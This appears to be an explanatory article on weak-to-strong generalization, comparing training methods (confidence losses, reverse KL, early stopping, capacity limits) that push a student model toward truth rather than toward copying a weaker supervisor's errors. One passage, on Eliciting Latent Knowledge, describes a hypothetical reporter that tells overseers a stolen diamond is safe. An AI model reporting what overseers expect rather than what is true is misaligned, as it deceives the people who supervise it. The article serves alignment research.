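# Training methods that push a student model toward the truth instead of toward imitating its supervisor

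## Two ways to fit a flawed supervisor's labels

Developers build most language models in two stages. Pretraining on a very large body of text gives the model most of its abilities. Fine-tuning then adjusts it on a smaller set of labelled examples. A label might record which of two chatbot replies is better, or whether a proposed answer to a science question is correct. Whoever produces the labels is the supervisor, and the model trained on them is the student. Fine-tuning works well while the supervisor can label the examples correctly. Once the student is more capable than the supervisor, some of the labels are mistakes that the student could have avoided by itself.

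A student trained on weak labels, which come from a supervisor who is sometimes wrong, can learn the task and answer according to its own best estimate of the truth (truth-tracking), or it can learn to predict what the supervisor would say, errors included (supervisor imitation). If a supervisor tends to mark long answers as correct, for example, a truth-tracking student learns to judge whether an answer is correct, while an imitating student learns something closer to judging whether it is correct or long. Both students give the same answer wherever the supervisor is right, so only the supervisor's mistakes can distinguish them, and outside an experiment nobody has a list of those mistakes.

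### The three-model experiment

Testing this with human supervisors is awkward, because scoring the student requires correct answers that the supervisor did not have. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a paper from OpenAI, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) therefore replaced the human with a small language model. For each task, they fine-tuned a small pretrained model on ground truth (the correct labels) to serve as the supervisor. It then labeled examples it had not trained on, and they fine-tuned a larger model, the student, on those weak labels. Separately, they fine-tuned the same large model on ground truth. The resulting score is the strong ceiling, the best the large model achieves with correct labels.

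The models came from the GPT-4 family and spanned seven orders of magnitude in pretraining compute. The researchers turned 22 language datasets into yes/no questions, balanced so that guessing scores 50%. The other tasks were chess puzzles and reward modelling, which involves predicting which of two replies a person would prefer. Developers use these predictions to train chatbots.

To put supervisors and students of all sizes on one scale, Burns and colleagues defined the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

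PGR = (student − supervisor) / (strong ceiling − supervisor)

If a supervisor scores 60%, its student scores 72% and the ceiling is 80%, the student has gained 12 of a possible 20 points, so its performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0.6. A student that only matches its supervisor gets 0, one that reaches the ceiling gets 1, and one that does worse than its supervisor gets a negative number. When the gap is small, PGR is very sensitive to small changes in accuracy. With a supervisor at 78% and a ceiling of 80%, a single point of accuracy changes PGR by 0.5. Calculating PGR also requires ground truth, which a developer with only weak labels doesn't have. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that they checked against ground truth many times while developing their methods, though they held out their largest model and about half of the language tasks.

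### Why the training loss favours imitation

Nothing in ordinary fine-tuning rewards the student for being right. On a yes/no question, let w be the probability that the supervisor gives to "yes" and f the probability that the student gives. Training minimises the cross-entropy:

loss = −w log f − (1 − w) log(1 − f)

Setting the derivative with respect to f to zero gives f = w, which does not include the correct answer. A student that answered every question correctly would be penalized on each item the supervisor got wrong, so it would score worse than a faithful copy of the supervisor. Burns and colleagues point out that, with unlimited data, fitting the weak labels should produce perfect imitation and a PGR of zero.

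That argument depends on the supervisor's errors being systematic, meaning that something in the input predicts them. If the supervisor instead flipped a random 40% of its labels, the student with the lowest loss would assign 60% probability to the true answer on every input, and would score 100% once its answers were rounded to yes or no.

Burns and colleagues tested this contrast by training probes, which are small linear classifiers, on one model's internal activations for SciQ, a set of science questions. The supervisor's probe could use only some of the features and the student's could use all of them, so the student was able to reproduce the supervisor exactly, and it barely improved on the supervisor. When the researchers instead flipped correct labels at random until the error rate was the same, the student did far better than its labels. In a mixed case, they added random noise to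 the labels of a supervisor that used 300 features. The student filtered out the noise but kept the supervisor's systematic errors, so it ended up close to the supervisor's noise-free accuracy.

Before these experiments, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) described the same worry in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. They imagined an AI system guarding a diamond. One part, the predictor, predicts what the security camera will show, and another, the reporter, answers people's questions about what is going on. The reporter could be a direct translator, which puts the predictor's representation of the situation into human terms, or a human simulator, which works out what a person would conclude from the footage. If someone steals the diamond and tampers with the camera to hide the theft, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator reports that it is safe. A single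 mistake by the human labellers gives the human simulator the lower training loss, because it copies the mistake. Christiano and colleagues nonetheless regard labelling errors as the more tractable half of the problem, since even perfect labels would leave the two reporters tied. Their example of a tolerable error rate is well below 1 in 10,000, for a learner that needs 10,000 examples. Weak supervisors in the OpenAI experiments were wrong thousands of times more often than that.

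So why does any student trained on weak labels beat its supervisor? The theoretical answers mostly come down to some obstacle that keeps the student from fitting the labels perfectly. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, derive improvement from the condition that the student cannot fit the supervisor's mistakes without making additional errors. *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) puts a number on the gain for regression tasks. Call the remaining distance between the student and the weak labels the misfit. The student's true error is then lower than the supervisor's by at least the misfit. Geometrically, training picks the point nearest to the weak labels among all the functions that the student can express. If those functions form a convex set that contains the truth, the three squared distances obey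 an inequality like Pythagoras's theorem:

(supervisor to truth)² ≥ (student to truth)² + (student to supervisor)²

A student that fits the labels exactly has zero misfit, so the theorem guarantees no improvement over the supervisor. The guarantee depends heavily on its assumptions, because a badly trained student also misfits its labels without being any closer to the truth. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) objects that such analyses often assume the student can express the truth, and that they do not explain why a larger student is usually necessary.

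The number of labels can also keep a student from outperforming its supervisor. Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied linear regression in which supervisor and student have the same form and train to convergence. The student outperforms the supervisor only when the number of weak labels is in an intermediate range, because too few provide too little signal and too many transmit the supervisor's noise. When they gave the student more features than the supervisor, they also found a second regime, in which the student's width filtered out the noise and extra labels helped. They cite a 2025 study of language models by Busbridge and colleagues, who found that adding labels from a teacher model eventually erased the student's advantage, even when the gap in capacity was large. The language-model study matches the unlimited-data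 argument more closely than linear regression can.

### Counting copied mistakes

PGR measures how much a student improved, but not how it erred. Burns and colleagues therefore also measured student-supervisor agreement, the share of test items on which the two give the same answer. They measured it separately for items the supervisor gets right and items it gets wrong.

The arithmetic for yes/no tasks shows why the split matters. Let p be the supervisor's accuracy, a the student's agreement with it on items the supervisor gets right, and b the agreement on its mistakes. Then:

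student accuracy = p·a + (1 − p)(1 − b)

overall agreement = p·a + (1 − p)·b

In the earlier example, the supervisor scores 60% and the student 72%. A student could reach 72% with a = 0.90 and b = 0.55, or with a = 0.80 and b = 0.40. PGR is 0.6 in both cases, but the first student copies 55% of the supervisor's mistakes, while the second copies only 40% and makes more mistakes of its own. These are different problems and probably need different fixes. Agreement on the supervisor's mistakes is a better measure of imitation than agreement on the items it gets right, because high agreement on those items is desirable under either hypothesis.

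A fair reference point for b is the ceiling model's value on the same items, since that model never saw a weak label. Zero is the wrong target because some questions are hard, and on a yes/no question, any student that misses an item the supervisor also missed will give the same answer. Overall agreement is still a useful rough check, since it exceeds the supervisor's accuracy exactly when the student copies more mistakes than it adds.

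### What happened without any intervention

In Burns and colleagues' 2023 experiments, students fine-tuned naively on weak labels beat their supervisors in almost every setting. The margin depended heavily on the task.

| Task | PGR with plain fine-tuning | Trend |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language tasks | Above 20% even with very weak supervisors; often above 50% for the largest students | Rises with student size |
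| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors; can exceed 40% when the two models are close in size | Falls with student size |
| Reward modelling | Roughly 10%; almost never above 20% | Poor throughout |

The reward-modelling row is the most worrying, because that task is the closest to how developers train chatbots. The chess results are also worrying, because some students trained on labels from much weaker supervisors scored lower than the same model did without fine-tuning.

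Agreement between student and supervisor was consistently high on all three kinds of task and often noticeably above the supervisor's accuracy, which means that students were copying errors. When the gap between the two models was large, the student's accuracy on ground truth could even start falling before it had gone through the data once. The problem extends beyond OpenAI's models and beyond classification. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) reports significant overfitting to erroneous weak labels in work on three series of language models and two mathematics benchmarks.

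In the OpenAI data, larger students surprisingly agreed with the supervisor's errors less than smaller students did, even though they have more capacity to fit those errors and doing so reduces their training loss. Researchers call this inverse scaling, because larger models do worse at the task they are trained on. Here the trend is desirable because that task is imitation. The pattern was strongest on the supervisor's mistakes and persisted when measured by cross-entropy instead of accuracy. Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models have trouble fitting the errors of smaller pretrained models, at least with limited fine-tuning data.

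Later work partly explains why. *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) argues that a student inherits the supervisor's errors that line up with the student's own main internal features. In the paper's theoretical model, errors outside those features do not carry over, however far the student overfits. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) considers how a student at 60% can learn from a supervisor at 70% and finish at 75%. It attributes this to complementary knowledge, meaning that each model can answer some questions that the other cannot. It tested this on 12 pairs of open models and 15 of the OpenAI language tasks, using a confidence-weighted loss instead of plain fine-tuning.

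A supervisor's accuracy therefore does not determine how good a teacher it is. Burns and colleagues made artificial label sets with identical error rates, placing the errors on the longest prompts in one set, on the shortest in another, and at random in a third. PGR varied greatly between the sets, and students learned the longest-prompt errors much faster than the errors of a real weak model. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) derives a compatible mathematical result, that the best supervisor can change with the student because each student filters errors differently.

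### Human errors may be easier to copy

The encouraging results are hard to extrapolate, mainly for a reason that Burns and colleagues raise themselves. Pretraining data contains an enormous amount of human writing, including its mistakes, but little that would teach a model to predict the errors of a small neural network. Future models will probably be very good at predicting what a person would think or say, so imitating a human supervisor may be much easier than imitating the supervisors in these experiments. The measured PGR may therefore overestimate how well the methods would work with human supervisors.

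One experiment took this to an extreme by adding the supervisor's verdict to every prompt, so that the student could imitate perfectly by copying it. With plain fine-tuning, average PGR on the language tasks fell from around 0.2 to 0.002. Real human supervision would presumably fall between these two conditions, since a model would have to predict the person's verdict rather than read it. Where it would fall is an important open question.

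*Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) provides some newer evidence on whether human and model errors differ in kind. It describes the mistakes of people and of reasoning models as small programs and tests whether a classifier can tell them apart. The classifier did modestly well, scoring 0.65 to 0.69 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For models more accurate than people, the difference was not reliably detectable. Lower-performing models made more errors that fitted no category, which suggests that their mistakes are less systematic. If this carries over to weak supervisors, small models make the kind of noise-like errors that students filter out most easily, which would support the caveat. This support is indirect because the study did not train a student on the errors.

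Another concern is that pretraining text probably includes questions much like the test questions, with human-level answers attached, which could make the student's knowledge artificially easy to draw out. Burns and colleagues partly address this with an image recognition experiment. They used AlexNet, an old image classifier with 56.6% accuracy, to supervise probes on DINO, a vision model pretrained without labels. The larger DINO model reached 64.2% against a ceiling of 74.9%, a PGR of about 0.42. So students can beat their supervisors without having seen labelled answers in pretraining, although AlexNet's errors are no more like human errors than a small language model's are.

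### What an intervention can change

Plain fine-tuning leaves the outcome to whatever happens to obstruct imitation. Deliberate interventions try to create the obstruction, and they act on different parts of training:

- Several alter the loss. They reward the student for confident answers of its own, hold it near its pretrained prior (what it would have answered before seeing any weak label), or penalise answers that contradict each other. Another option is to train a deliberately limited bias-only model to account for the systematic errors, so that the student gains nothing by learning them.
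- Early stopping and limits on fine-tuning capacity restrict the amount of training, in the hope that the student learns the task before it learns the errors.
- Erasure methods work on the representation, removing from the student's activations the information that identifies the supervisor or predicts its mistakes.
- Some methods edit the inputs, either by adding a labeler tag that states who produced each label or by withholding the evidence that misled the supervisor.
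- Training on several supervisors changes the source of the labels. It helps to the extent that their errors differ, because a student cannot then fit all of the labels by copying one supervisor.

Automated search for better training methods can combine or vary any of these.

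## Rewarding the student's own confident answers

Plain fine-tuning trains the student only on the weak label for each item. The auxiliary confidence loss adds a second target, the student's own current answer, and so rewards the student for being confident in an answer even when the weak label contradicts it. Burns and colleagues introduced this loss in the 2023 OpenAI experiments, where it was their best method on the language tasks.

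### How the loss works

As before, f and w are the student's and the supervisor's probabilities of "yes". Let h be the student's answer after rounding: 1 if f is above a threshold t, and 0 otherwise. The loss is

L = (1 − α)·CE(f, w) + α·CE(f, h)

Here CE(f, q) is the cross-entropy from plain fine-tuning with q as the target, and α sets the weight of the student's own answer. Cross-entropy is linear in the target, so the two terms combine into one:

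L = CE(f, (1 − α)·w + α·h)

This method is ordinary fine-tuning on edited labels. Each label is a weighted average of the supervisor's answer and the student's, so it changes whenever the student's answer does. A penalty for moving away from the pretrained model, by contrast, keeps the student close to the answers it started with.

If an item has a weak label of 0.8, the student predicts 0.3 and the threshold is 0.5, then the student's answer rounds to 0. The mixed target is therefore 0.8(1 − α), which falls below 0.5 once α exceeds 0.375. At α = 0.5 the target is 0.4, so training moves the student from 0.3 to 0.4. The student becomes less confident but still answers "no". At α = 0.75 the target is 0.2, so the student becomes more confident in "no", contradicting the supervisor.

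Burns and colleagues used a maximum α of 0.75 for their largest students and 0.5 for the rest. Even at 0.5, when the student answers "no", its target is half the weak label, which is below 0.5 however sure the supervisor was. When the student answers "yes", its target is likewise above 0.5. The weak label on an item can therefore change how confident the student should be, but not which answer it should give. The supervisor still has some indirect influence, because training on one item also changes the student's answers on others.

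This makes early training important. Burns and colleagues raised α linearly from 0 to its maximum over the first 20% of training, so the student at first learns mostly from the weak labels. With a maximum of 0.5, α reaches the example's threshold of 0.375 after 15% of training. If the weak label has switched the student's answer to "yes" by then, the extra term reinforces the supervisor's answer from that point on.

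For each batch, Burns and colleagues set the threshold at the median of the student's predictions, so that exactly half lay above it. With a threshold fixed at 0.5, a student could satisfy the second term by confidently answering "yes" to everything. The median threshold prevents this, but it builds in the assumption that half of the correct answers are "yes". That was roughly true of their balanced language tasks. If 80% of the correct answers were "yes", a median threshold would round about 30% of items to the wrong side, even for a student that ranked every item perfectly.

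The balancing step had little effect for most model pairs and datasets but helped significantly in a few. Burns and colleagues recommend estimating the class proportions from the supervisor's predictions when the data is unbalanced, and they report negative results with confidence losses on highly unbalanced data. They also consider the step practical only when there are few classes, which excludes most tasks where a model writes free text.

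### The 2023 results and a replication

With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the loss raised median PGR across the 22 language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. GPT-4, trained with the loss on labels from a GPT-2-level supervisor, performed close to the level of GPT-3.5. Small students did slightly worse with the loss than with plain fine-tuning. The loss also helped little or hurt performance on some datasets where the supervisor and student were close in size, or where larger models did worse even when trained on correct labels.

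Agreement with the supervisor also fell, mainly on the items the supervisor got wrong. In a few of the most successful settings, overall agreement dropped below the student's accuracy. By the formulas given earlier, this happens on yes/no tasks exactly when the student copies fewer than half of the supervisor's mistakes. These drops in agreement are better evidence of reduced imitation than the rise in PGR alone.

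EleutherAI tried to reproduce the effect with Qwen1.5 0.5B as supervisor and Llama 3 8B as student. It used 25 datasets, made up of the OpenAI language tasks plus a few additions, and excluded four on which every model was nearly perfect. The students trained for three epochs with LoRA, a method that updates only a small set of added weights, with early stopping based on their fit to held-out weak labels. The loss used α = 0.5 and a threshold at the median of the last 32 predictions. The group measured performance by ROC AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random correct item above a random incorrect one.

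The confidence loss beat plain cross-entropy on 16 of the 21 datasets, but EleutherAI concluded that the evidence for a positive effect on a typical dataset was weak. Its tests, which depend on the size of each difference, gave one-sided p-values of 0.135 (paired t-test) and 0.079 (Wilcoxon signed-rank test). A test that only counted wins and losses would have given about 0.013, so the five losses must have been larger than the typical win.

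The replication doesn't contradict the OpenAI result, because it tested a different range of model sizes. EleutherAI assumed that GPT-4 has about 2 trillion parameters and that training compute grows with the square of model size. Under those assumptions, its two models fall in a part of the OpenAI plot where the confidence loss had little effect. OpenAI's large gains came from much larger students.

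EleutherAI also tried two alternatives, and neither was convincingly better than cross-entropy:

- The entropy loss uses the student's unrounded prediction as the second target, which amounts to a penalty on uncertainty. It exerts no push at all on a student at exactly 0.5, whereas the rounded version pushes hard on items near the threshold.
- The confidence-window loss adds no reward. It trains on the weak labels, but skips every item on which the student's confidence exceeds a cutoff, set at the median confidence of the weak labels.

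Burns and colleagues had already found that penalizing uncertainty helped when they trained only a linear classifier on frozen activations. When they fine-tuned the whole model, it generally worked less well than the rounded version.

### Protecting confident answers without rewarding them

Some losses make the student's confident answers harder to change but don't push them any further. One of these, also from the 2023 paper, multiplies the two models' probabilities for each answer and rescales the results to sum to 1. For a yes/no item the target is

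q = wf / (wf + (1 − w)(1 − f))

With w = 0.8 and f = 0.3 this gives 0.63, so the supervisor's answer prevails because the supervisor is more confident. The student's answer prevails only if f is below 0.2. Even then, the target is closer to the supervisor's answer than f is. For example, f = 0.1 gives a target of 0.31. Repeated training on the same item would therefore lead the student to adopt the supervisor's answer, although a very confident student would move slowly.

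In preliminary experiments, this product loss consistently beat plain fine-tuning on two language tasks but did much worse than the main confidence loss. But it needs no batch threshold, so Burns and colleagues thought it might be adaptable to tasks where the model generates text.

Reversing the direction of the loss has a similar protective effect. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and it depends on which of them comes first:

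forward KL = w log(w/f) + (1 − w) log((1 − w)/(1 − f))

reverse KL = f log(f/w) + (1 − f) log((1 − f)/(1 − w))

Minimising forward KL is the same as plain cross-entropy training, since the two losses differ only by a term that does not depend on the student. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025) proposed reverse KL instead in *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice*. They argue that forward KL makes the student match the supervisor's whole distribution, including unreliable probabilities on unlikely answers, while reverse KL lets it concentrate on the answers the supervisor is confident about.

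That intuition fits tasks with many possible answers better than it fits yes/no questions. With only two answers, both divergences reach their minimum at f = w, so a student that could fit every label would imitate the supervisor under either. The difference is in how hard each one pulls on the way there. With respect to the student's log-odds, log(f/(1 − f)), the gradients are:

forward: f − w

reverse: f(1 − f) · (student's log-odds − supervisor's log-odds)

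The factor f(1 − f) in the reverse KL gradient shrinks towards zero as the student becomes confident. If the weak label is 0.8 and the student is at 0.3, forward and reverse KL pull the student towards the label almost equally, at 0.50 and 0.47. If the student is at 0.02, almost certain of "no", the pulls are 0.78 and 0.10. Reverse KL therefore mostly preserves the student's confident disagreements with the label, provided that training stops before the small pulls add up.

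Yao and colleagues also prove a guarantee for reverse KL:

KL(truth, student) ≤ KL(truth, supervisor) − KL(student, supervisor)

This result has the same form as the misfit inequality for squared error and relies on similar assumptions. Those assumptions best fit training that adjusts only the last linear layer. The advantage may not be specific to reverse KL. In synthetic experiments, *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) found that the student's gain was about equal to its disagreement with the supervisor under both forward and reverse KL.

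The experiments are more favourable. Yao and colleagues trained reward models on 4,000 weakly labelled comparisons, using one dataset on harmlessness and another on helpfulness. Reverse KL beat forward KL in all 12 settings with GPT-2 models, and smaller Pythia models showed similar trends. Reverse cross-entropy, a related loss, matched or beat standard cross-entropy in 10 of 12 settings. Adding the confidence term gave a modest further improvement, and reverse cross-entropy still did better than standard cross-entropy when both included it.

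However, reverse cross-entropy is minimised on any single item when the student is completely certain of whichever answer the supervisor favours. If f is the student's probability and w is the supervisor's, the loss is −f log w − (1 − f) log(1 − w), which is linear in f and so has its minimum at 0 or 1. Yao and colleagues warn that reverse KL may amplify extreme noise and the supervisor's biases. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* proposes blending reverse and standard cross-entropy according to how far each weak label is from 0.5.

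### Tests from 2025 on larger open models

Lang, Huang and Li (2025), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, compared most of these losses on one student, Qwen-14B, with either GPT-2 or Qwen-1.8B as supervisor. The tasks were SciQ, BoolQ (yes/no questions about a passage) and CosmosQA (commonsense questions about a story). They also tested an adaptive loss, which adjusts α during training, and the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of the two KL losses. The figures are PGR in percent.

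| Loss | SciQ (GPT-2) | BoolQ (GPT-2) | CosmosQA (GPT-2) | SciQ (Qwen-1.8B) | BoolQ (Qwen-1.8B) | CosmosQA (Qwen-1.8B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 46.0 | 3.9 | 21.4 | 44.8 | 17.6 | 21.2 |
| Auxiliary confidence | 61.0 | −10.8 | 27.5 | 59.4 | 32.9 | 20.9 |
| Product | 58.9 | −15.6 | 27.6 | 58.3 | 32.3 | 36.1 |
| Adaptive | 32.4 | −8.3 | 2.7 | 60.4 | 26.1 | 9.4 |
| Reverse KL | 48.1 | 5.5 | 30.7 | 50.0 | 33.7 | 31.4 |
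| Jensen-Shannon | 53.3 | 3.6 | 21.2 | 52.1 | 40.1 | 25.6 |

The auxiliary confidence loss improved on plain fine-tuning in four of six cases. Reverse KL improved on it in all six, although two of the gains were only about 2 points. The auxiliary confidence, product, reverse KL and Jensen-Shannon losses had similar averages, between 31.8 and 33.2, but differed more in their worst cases. On BoolQ with the GPT-2 supervisor, the auxiliary confidence loss left the student at 62.2% accuracy, below the supervisor's 64.9%.

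Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, tested the confidence loss mostly in settings where the supervisor had been trained on a different kind of data than it had to label. The loss did worse than plain fine-tuning in all five comparisons on Amazon reviews, which used Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B as students. The differences in accuracy were all under 0.6 points, although some of the drops in PGR were large (from 10.9% to 0.5% in one case). On medical exam questions, the loss gained 0.3 points with one student and made practically no difference with a larger one. It did better on images, improving accuracy on three of four datasets, including ImageNet (from 66.8% to 68.3%).

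These students all have 70 billion parameters or fewer, a small fraction of EleutherAI's estimate for GPT-4. The 2025 results therefore show that the loss is unreliable for mid-sized models, but not whether the largest 2023 gains would recur with much larger ones.

### When the student's answer is the wrong one to reinforce

The confidence term reinforces the student's current answer whether or not it is correct. That answer may come from good pretraining, a common misconception or an error the student has just learned from the supervisor.

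This probably explains much of the BoolQ failure. The GPT-2 supervisors were 65% to 67% accurate on all three tasks, so their error rates can't explain why the confidence loss added 15 points of PGR on SciQ and removed nearly 15 on BoolQ. But plain fine-tuning brought the student to 78% accuracy on SciQ and only 66% on BoolQ, so the confidence loss had many more wrong answers to reinforce on BoolQ. With the better supervisor, the plain student reached 81% on BoolQ and the confidence loss helped. CosmosQA fits this explanation less well, because the loss stopped helping there when the supervisor improved.

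*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives some support to the same explanation with a newer student, Qwen3-4B-Base. AI agents searched for training methods on chat preferences. One method that relied heavily on the answers the student gave before training carried over to mathematics but failed on code, where those answers were much weaker. A more successful method, with a PGR of 0.93 on chat preferences, rewarded confident predictions only to the extent that they stayed consistent when the two replies being compared swapped places.

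Human supervision could be a harder case, because the student's most confident answer may be its prediction of what a person would say. The confidence loss would then strengthen imitation of the supervisor, and the student's uncertainty would fall during training just as it would if the student were moving toward the truth. This is an argument, not a measured result.

One response is to check whether the student knows the answer before reinforcing it. Lang and colleagues trained Qwen-14B to predict whether its own answer would be correct. Where the predicted probability was above 0.8, the student trained on its own answer. Otherwise it trained on the weak label, adjusted towards the labels of similar questions. This method beat every loss in the table on all six combinations, with a PGR of 14.9% on BoolQ with the GPT-2 supervisor. Unlike the confidence loss, it needs ground truth from other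 datasets to train the predictor, and it works only if the student's ability to judge its own answers carries over to questions that nobody can check. A different kind of filter trains the student only on labels that the supervisor is sure of, but Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, found that choosing labels by the supervisor's raw confidence gained little over choosing at random.

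## Early stopping and limits on fine-tuning capacity

Unlike the confidence loss, which changes the student's training target, early stopping and capacity limits keep the weak labels as the target but prevent the student from fitting them closely. Early stopping ends training before the student fully fits the labels. A capacity limit restricts what training can change in the model, for example by updating only a few parameters. Both methods rely on the assumption that a pretrained student already has most of what it needs for the task, so it should learn the task quickly and with small changes, while the supervisor's errors should take longer to learn.

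EleutherAI describes this in Bayesian terms. The weak labels are stronger evidence for the supervisor's heuristics than for the truth, but the student starts with a higher prior on the truth. As a toy example, suppose the student starts at odds of 1,000 to 1 in favour of the truth, and each wrong label doubles the relative odds of imitation. Ten wrong labels make the odds about even, so training has to end before the student sees that many.

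Whether students learn their supervisor's errors later than the correct answers depends on the kind of error. When the errors came from a real weak model, Burns and colleagues often saw students generalise well at first and begin to learn the errors later. Students learned the longest-prompt errors much faster, which left less time to stop training. When the errors were random, students often kept improving throughout training, so stopping early would only have lowered their accuracy.

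### How much the right stopping point is worth

In the OpenAI reward-modelling experiments, accuracy on ground truth typically rose until the end of training when student and supervisor were close in size. When the gap was larger, accuracy fell during the first pass through the data. This is an unusual kind of overfitting. Overfitting usually means memorising examples seen several times, but these students had seen no example twice and were learning errors that recurred across examples.

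To measure how much training too long hurt performance, Burns and colleagues picked the point in training where ground-truth accuracy was highest. On reward modelling, stopping there added about 5 percentage points of PGR. On the language tasks, it added 15 points over the end of training and 10 points over stopping by held-out weak labels. Stopping by weak labels captured only about a third of the available gain.

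These figures are upper limits for early stopping, since a developer with only weak labels cannot identify the best stopping point. They are also slightly too high, because the highest of many noisy measurements is partly due to luck. On reward modelling, even stopping at the best point closed less than half of the gap. Results improved when Burns and colleagues first trained the models on the text of the dialogues, ignoring the preference labels. Combined with stopping at the best point, this brought PGR to between 30% and 40%.

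The confidence loss seems to prevent some of the same damage. When the gap between student and supervisor was large, stopping at the true optimum instead of the point chosen using weak labels improved results by 15 points with plain fine-tuning but only about 5 with the confidence loss.

### Why weak labels pick the wrong moment

Developers normally decide when to stop training by testing the model on held-out examples. This detects memorisation, because memorised training labels don't help on new inputs, but it doesn't detect the supervisor's systematic errors. If a supervisor marks long answers as correct, it does so on the held-out examples too, so a student that learns this habit scores better on them.

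The agreement formulas from the first section show how the score and the accuracy can move in opposite directions. In this invented example, the supervisor is 70% accurate:

| Point in training | Agreement where supervisor is right | Agreement on supervisor's mistakes | Accuracy on ground truth | Score on weak labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midway | 90% | 50% | 78.0% | 78.0% |
| End | 94% | 70% | 74.8% | 86.8% |

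The student's true accuracy has fallen by 3 points because it copies more of the supervisor's mistakes, but its accuracy measured against the weak labels has risen by almost 9 points.

Random errors don't cause this problem. If a share e of the labels is wrong at random, then

score on weak labels = e + (1 − 2e) × accuracy

If the weak labels' errors are random and their error rate e is below one half, a student's score against those labels rises and falls with its true accuracy. Weak labels would then identify the right stopping point, given enough held-out examples. Using them to decide when to stop is therefore reasonable under random noise, but a supervisor with systematic errors violates that assumption.

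A trusted set, a small set of examples with labels known to be correct, would solve the problem in principle, but its size limits how precisely it can locate the peak. With 1,000 trusted examples, an accuracy near 65% has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points, although comparing two checkpoints on the same examples is usually less noisy than that. EleutherAI makes a broader case for such a set, arguing that even if a student happens to generalise in the desired direction, someone has to verify this with a signal more reliable than ordinary human supervision.

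### Limits on what fine-tuning can change

Capacity limits avoid the question of when to stop. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), for example, freezes each of the model's weight matrices M and trains only a correction made from two thin matrices:

M′ = M + BA

If M is 4,096 by 4,096 and the correction has rank 8, training adjusts 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Burns and colleagues tried LoRA at a range of ranks and found no improvement over ordinary fine-tuning. They found no significant improvement from stronger weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero, or from dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. They also saw no gain from training a linear classifier on the frozen model before updating all of its layers, which is meant to protect the pretrained representation, or from averaging the student's weights over the course of training.

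The experiments were preliminary, and Burns and colleagues did not tune each method optimally. They also point out that their students were already bad at imitating the weak labels, so regularisation might matter more for students that can fit the labels well. This can only be part of the explanation, since ideal stopping would have added 15 points on the language tasks, which means the students did overfit and these limits did not prevent it.

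A likely reason is that the number of trainable parameters is a poor guide to which errors a student can learn. If the student already represents the length of an answer, a small change may be enough to make it favour long answers. A rank-8 correction could easily encode that preference. A limit strict enough to stop the student from learning it might also stop the student from learning the task.

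Fitting the weak labels less closely does not necessarily make a student more accurate. When Burns and colleagues added random noise to the weak labels, students reproduced the supervisor's labels less well, especially early in training, but did not end up more accurate. A limit on fine-tuning is useful only if it hinders learning the supervisor's errors more than it hinders learning the task.

EleutherAI's students already worked under two of these restrictions, rank-8 LoRA and early stopping by weak labels. It reports no comparison with unrestricted fine-tuning, so its results don't show whether either one helped. It did test a much stricter limit by training probes on the weak labels, using activations from the middle layer of the pretrained Llama 3 8B. One kind was logistic regression with a penalty on large weights. The other predicted each answer from the weak labels of the 50 training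 examples with the most similar activations. EleutherAI used the probes in three ways:

- As classifiers in their own right, they did poorly on many datasets, although they occasionally beat the fine-tuned student.
- As filters, they identified the 10% of training examples where probe and weak label disagreed most. The student then trained on the rest.
- As relabellers, they replaced the supervisor's labels with their own predictions before the student was fine-tuned.

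All three did worse overall than ordinary weak-to-strong training. Changing the layer or the regularisation strength did not clearly improve the results. On most datasets, the nearest-neighbour probes got steadily worse as they averaged over more neighbours, so heavier smoothing seems to have removed useful information along with the errors.

EleutherAI also tried strong-to-strong training, a form of repeated self-training. The trained student relabels its own training data, and a fresh copy of the pretrained model trains on the new labels. If the first student is more accurate than the supervisor, the second starts with better labels and would do no worse than the first even if it copied them perfectly. Two rounds gave no consistent improvement. EleutherAI suggests that after many rounds the student might converge on whatever function is most salient to it, even if that function is unrelated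 to the task.

EleutherAI concludes that plain training may already elicit nearly everything these models know about these tasks. This is plausible for an 8-billion-parameter student, but it doesn't fit the OpenAI results as well, since stopping training at the ideal point recovered more than plain training did.

### What linear probes miss

A set of comparisons by Burns and colleagues helps explain why such a strict limit is costly. They averaged accuracy over a subset of their language tasks:

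| Training procedure | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Linear probe on the pretrained model, using ground truth | 72% |
| Fine-tuning on weak labels, then a linear probe using ground truth | 78% |
| Fine-tuning on ground truth | 82% |

Even with perfect labels, a student limited to a linear probe scores 10 points lower than one that is fully fine-tuned. The pretrained model's final activations evidently don't represent these tasks fully linearly. A probe therefore prevents the student from learning some of the supervisor's errors, but also from learning part of the task.

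The 78% result is more encouraging. Fine-tuning on weak labels made the correct answers easier to recover from the activations with a linear probe, which closed 60% of the gap. Fine-tuning followed by probing also clearly outperformed the ordinary student trained on weak labels, so that student's activations contained information about the truth that its answers did not use. At least some of the imitation therefore seems to arise in the last step, when the student turns its activations into an answer.

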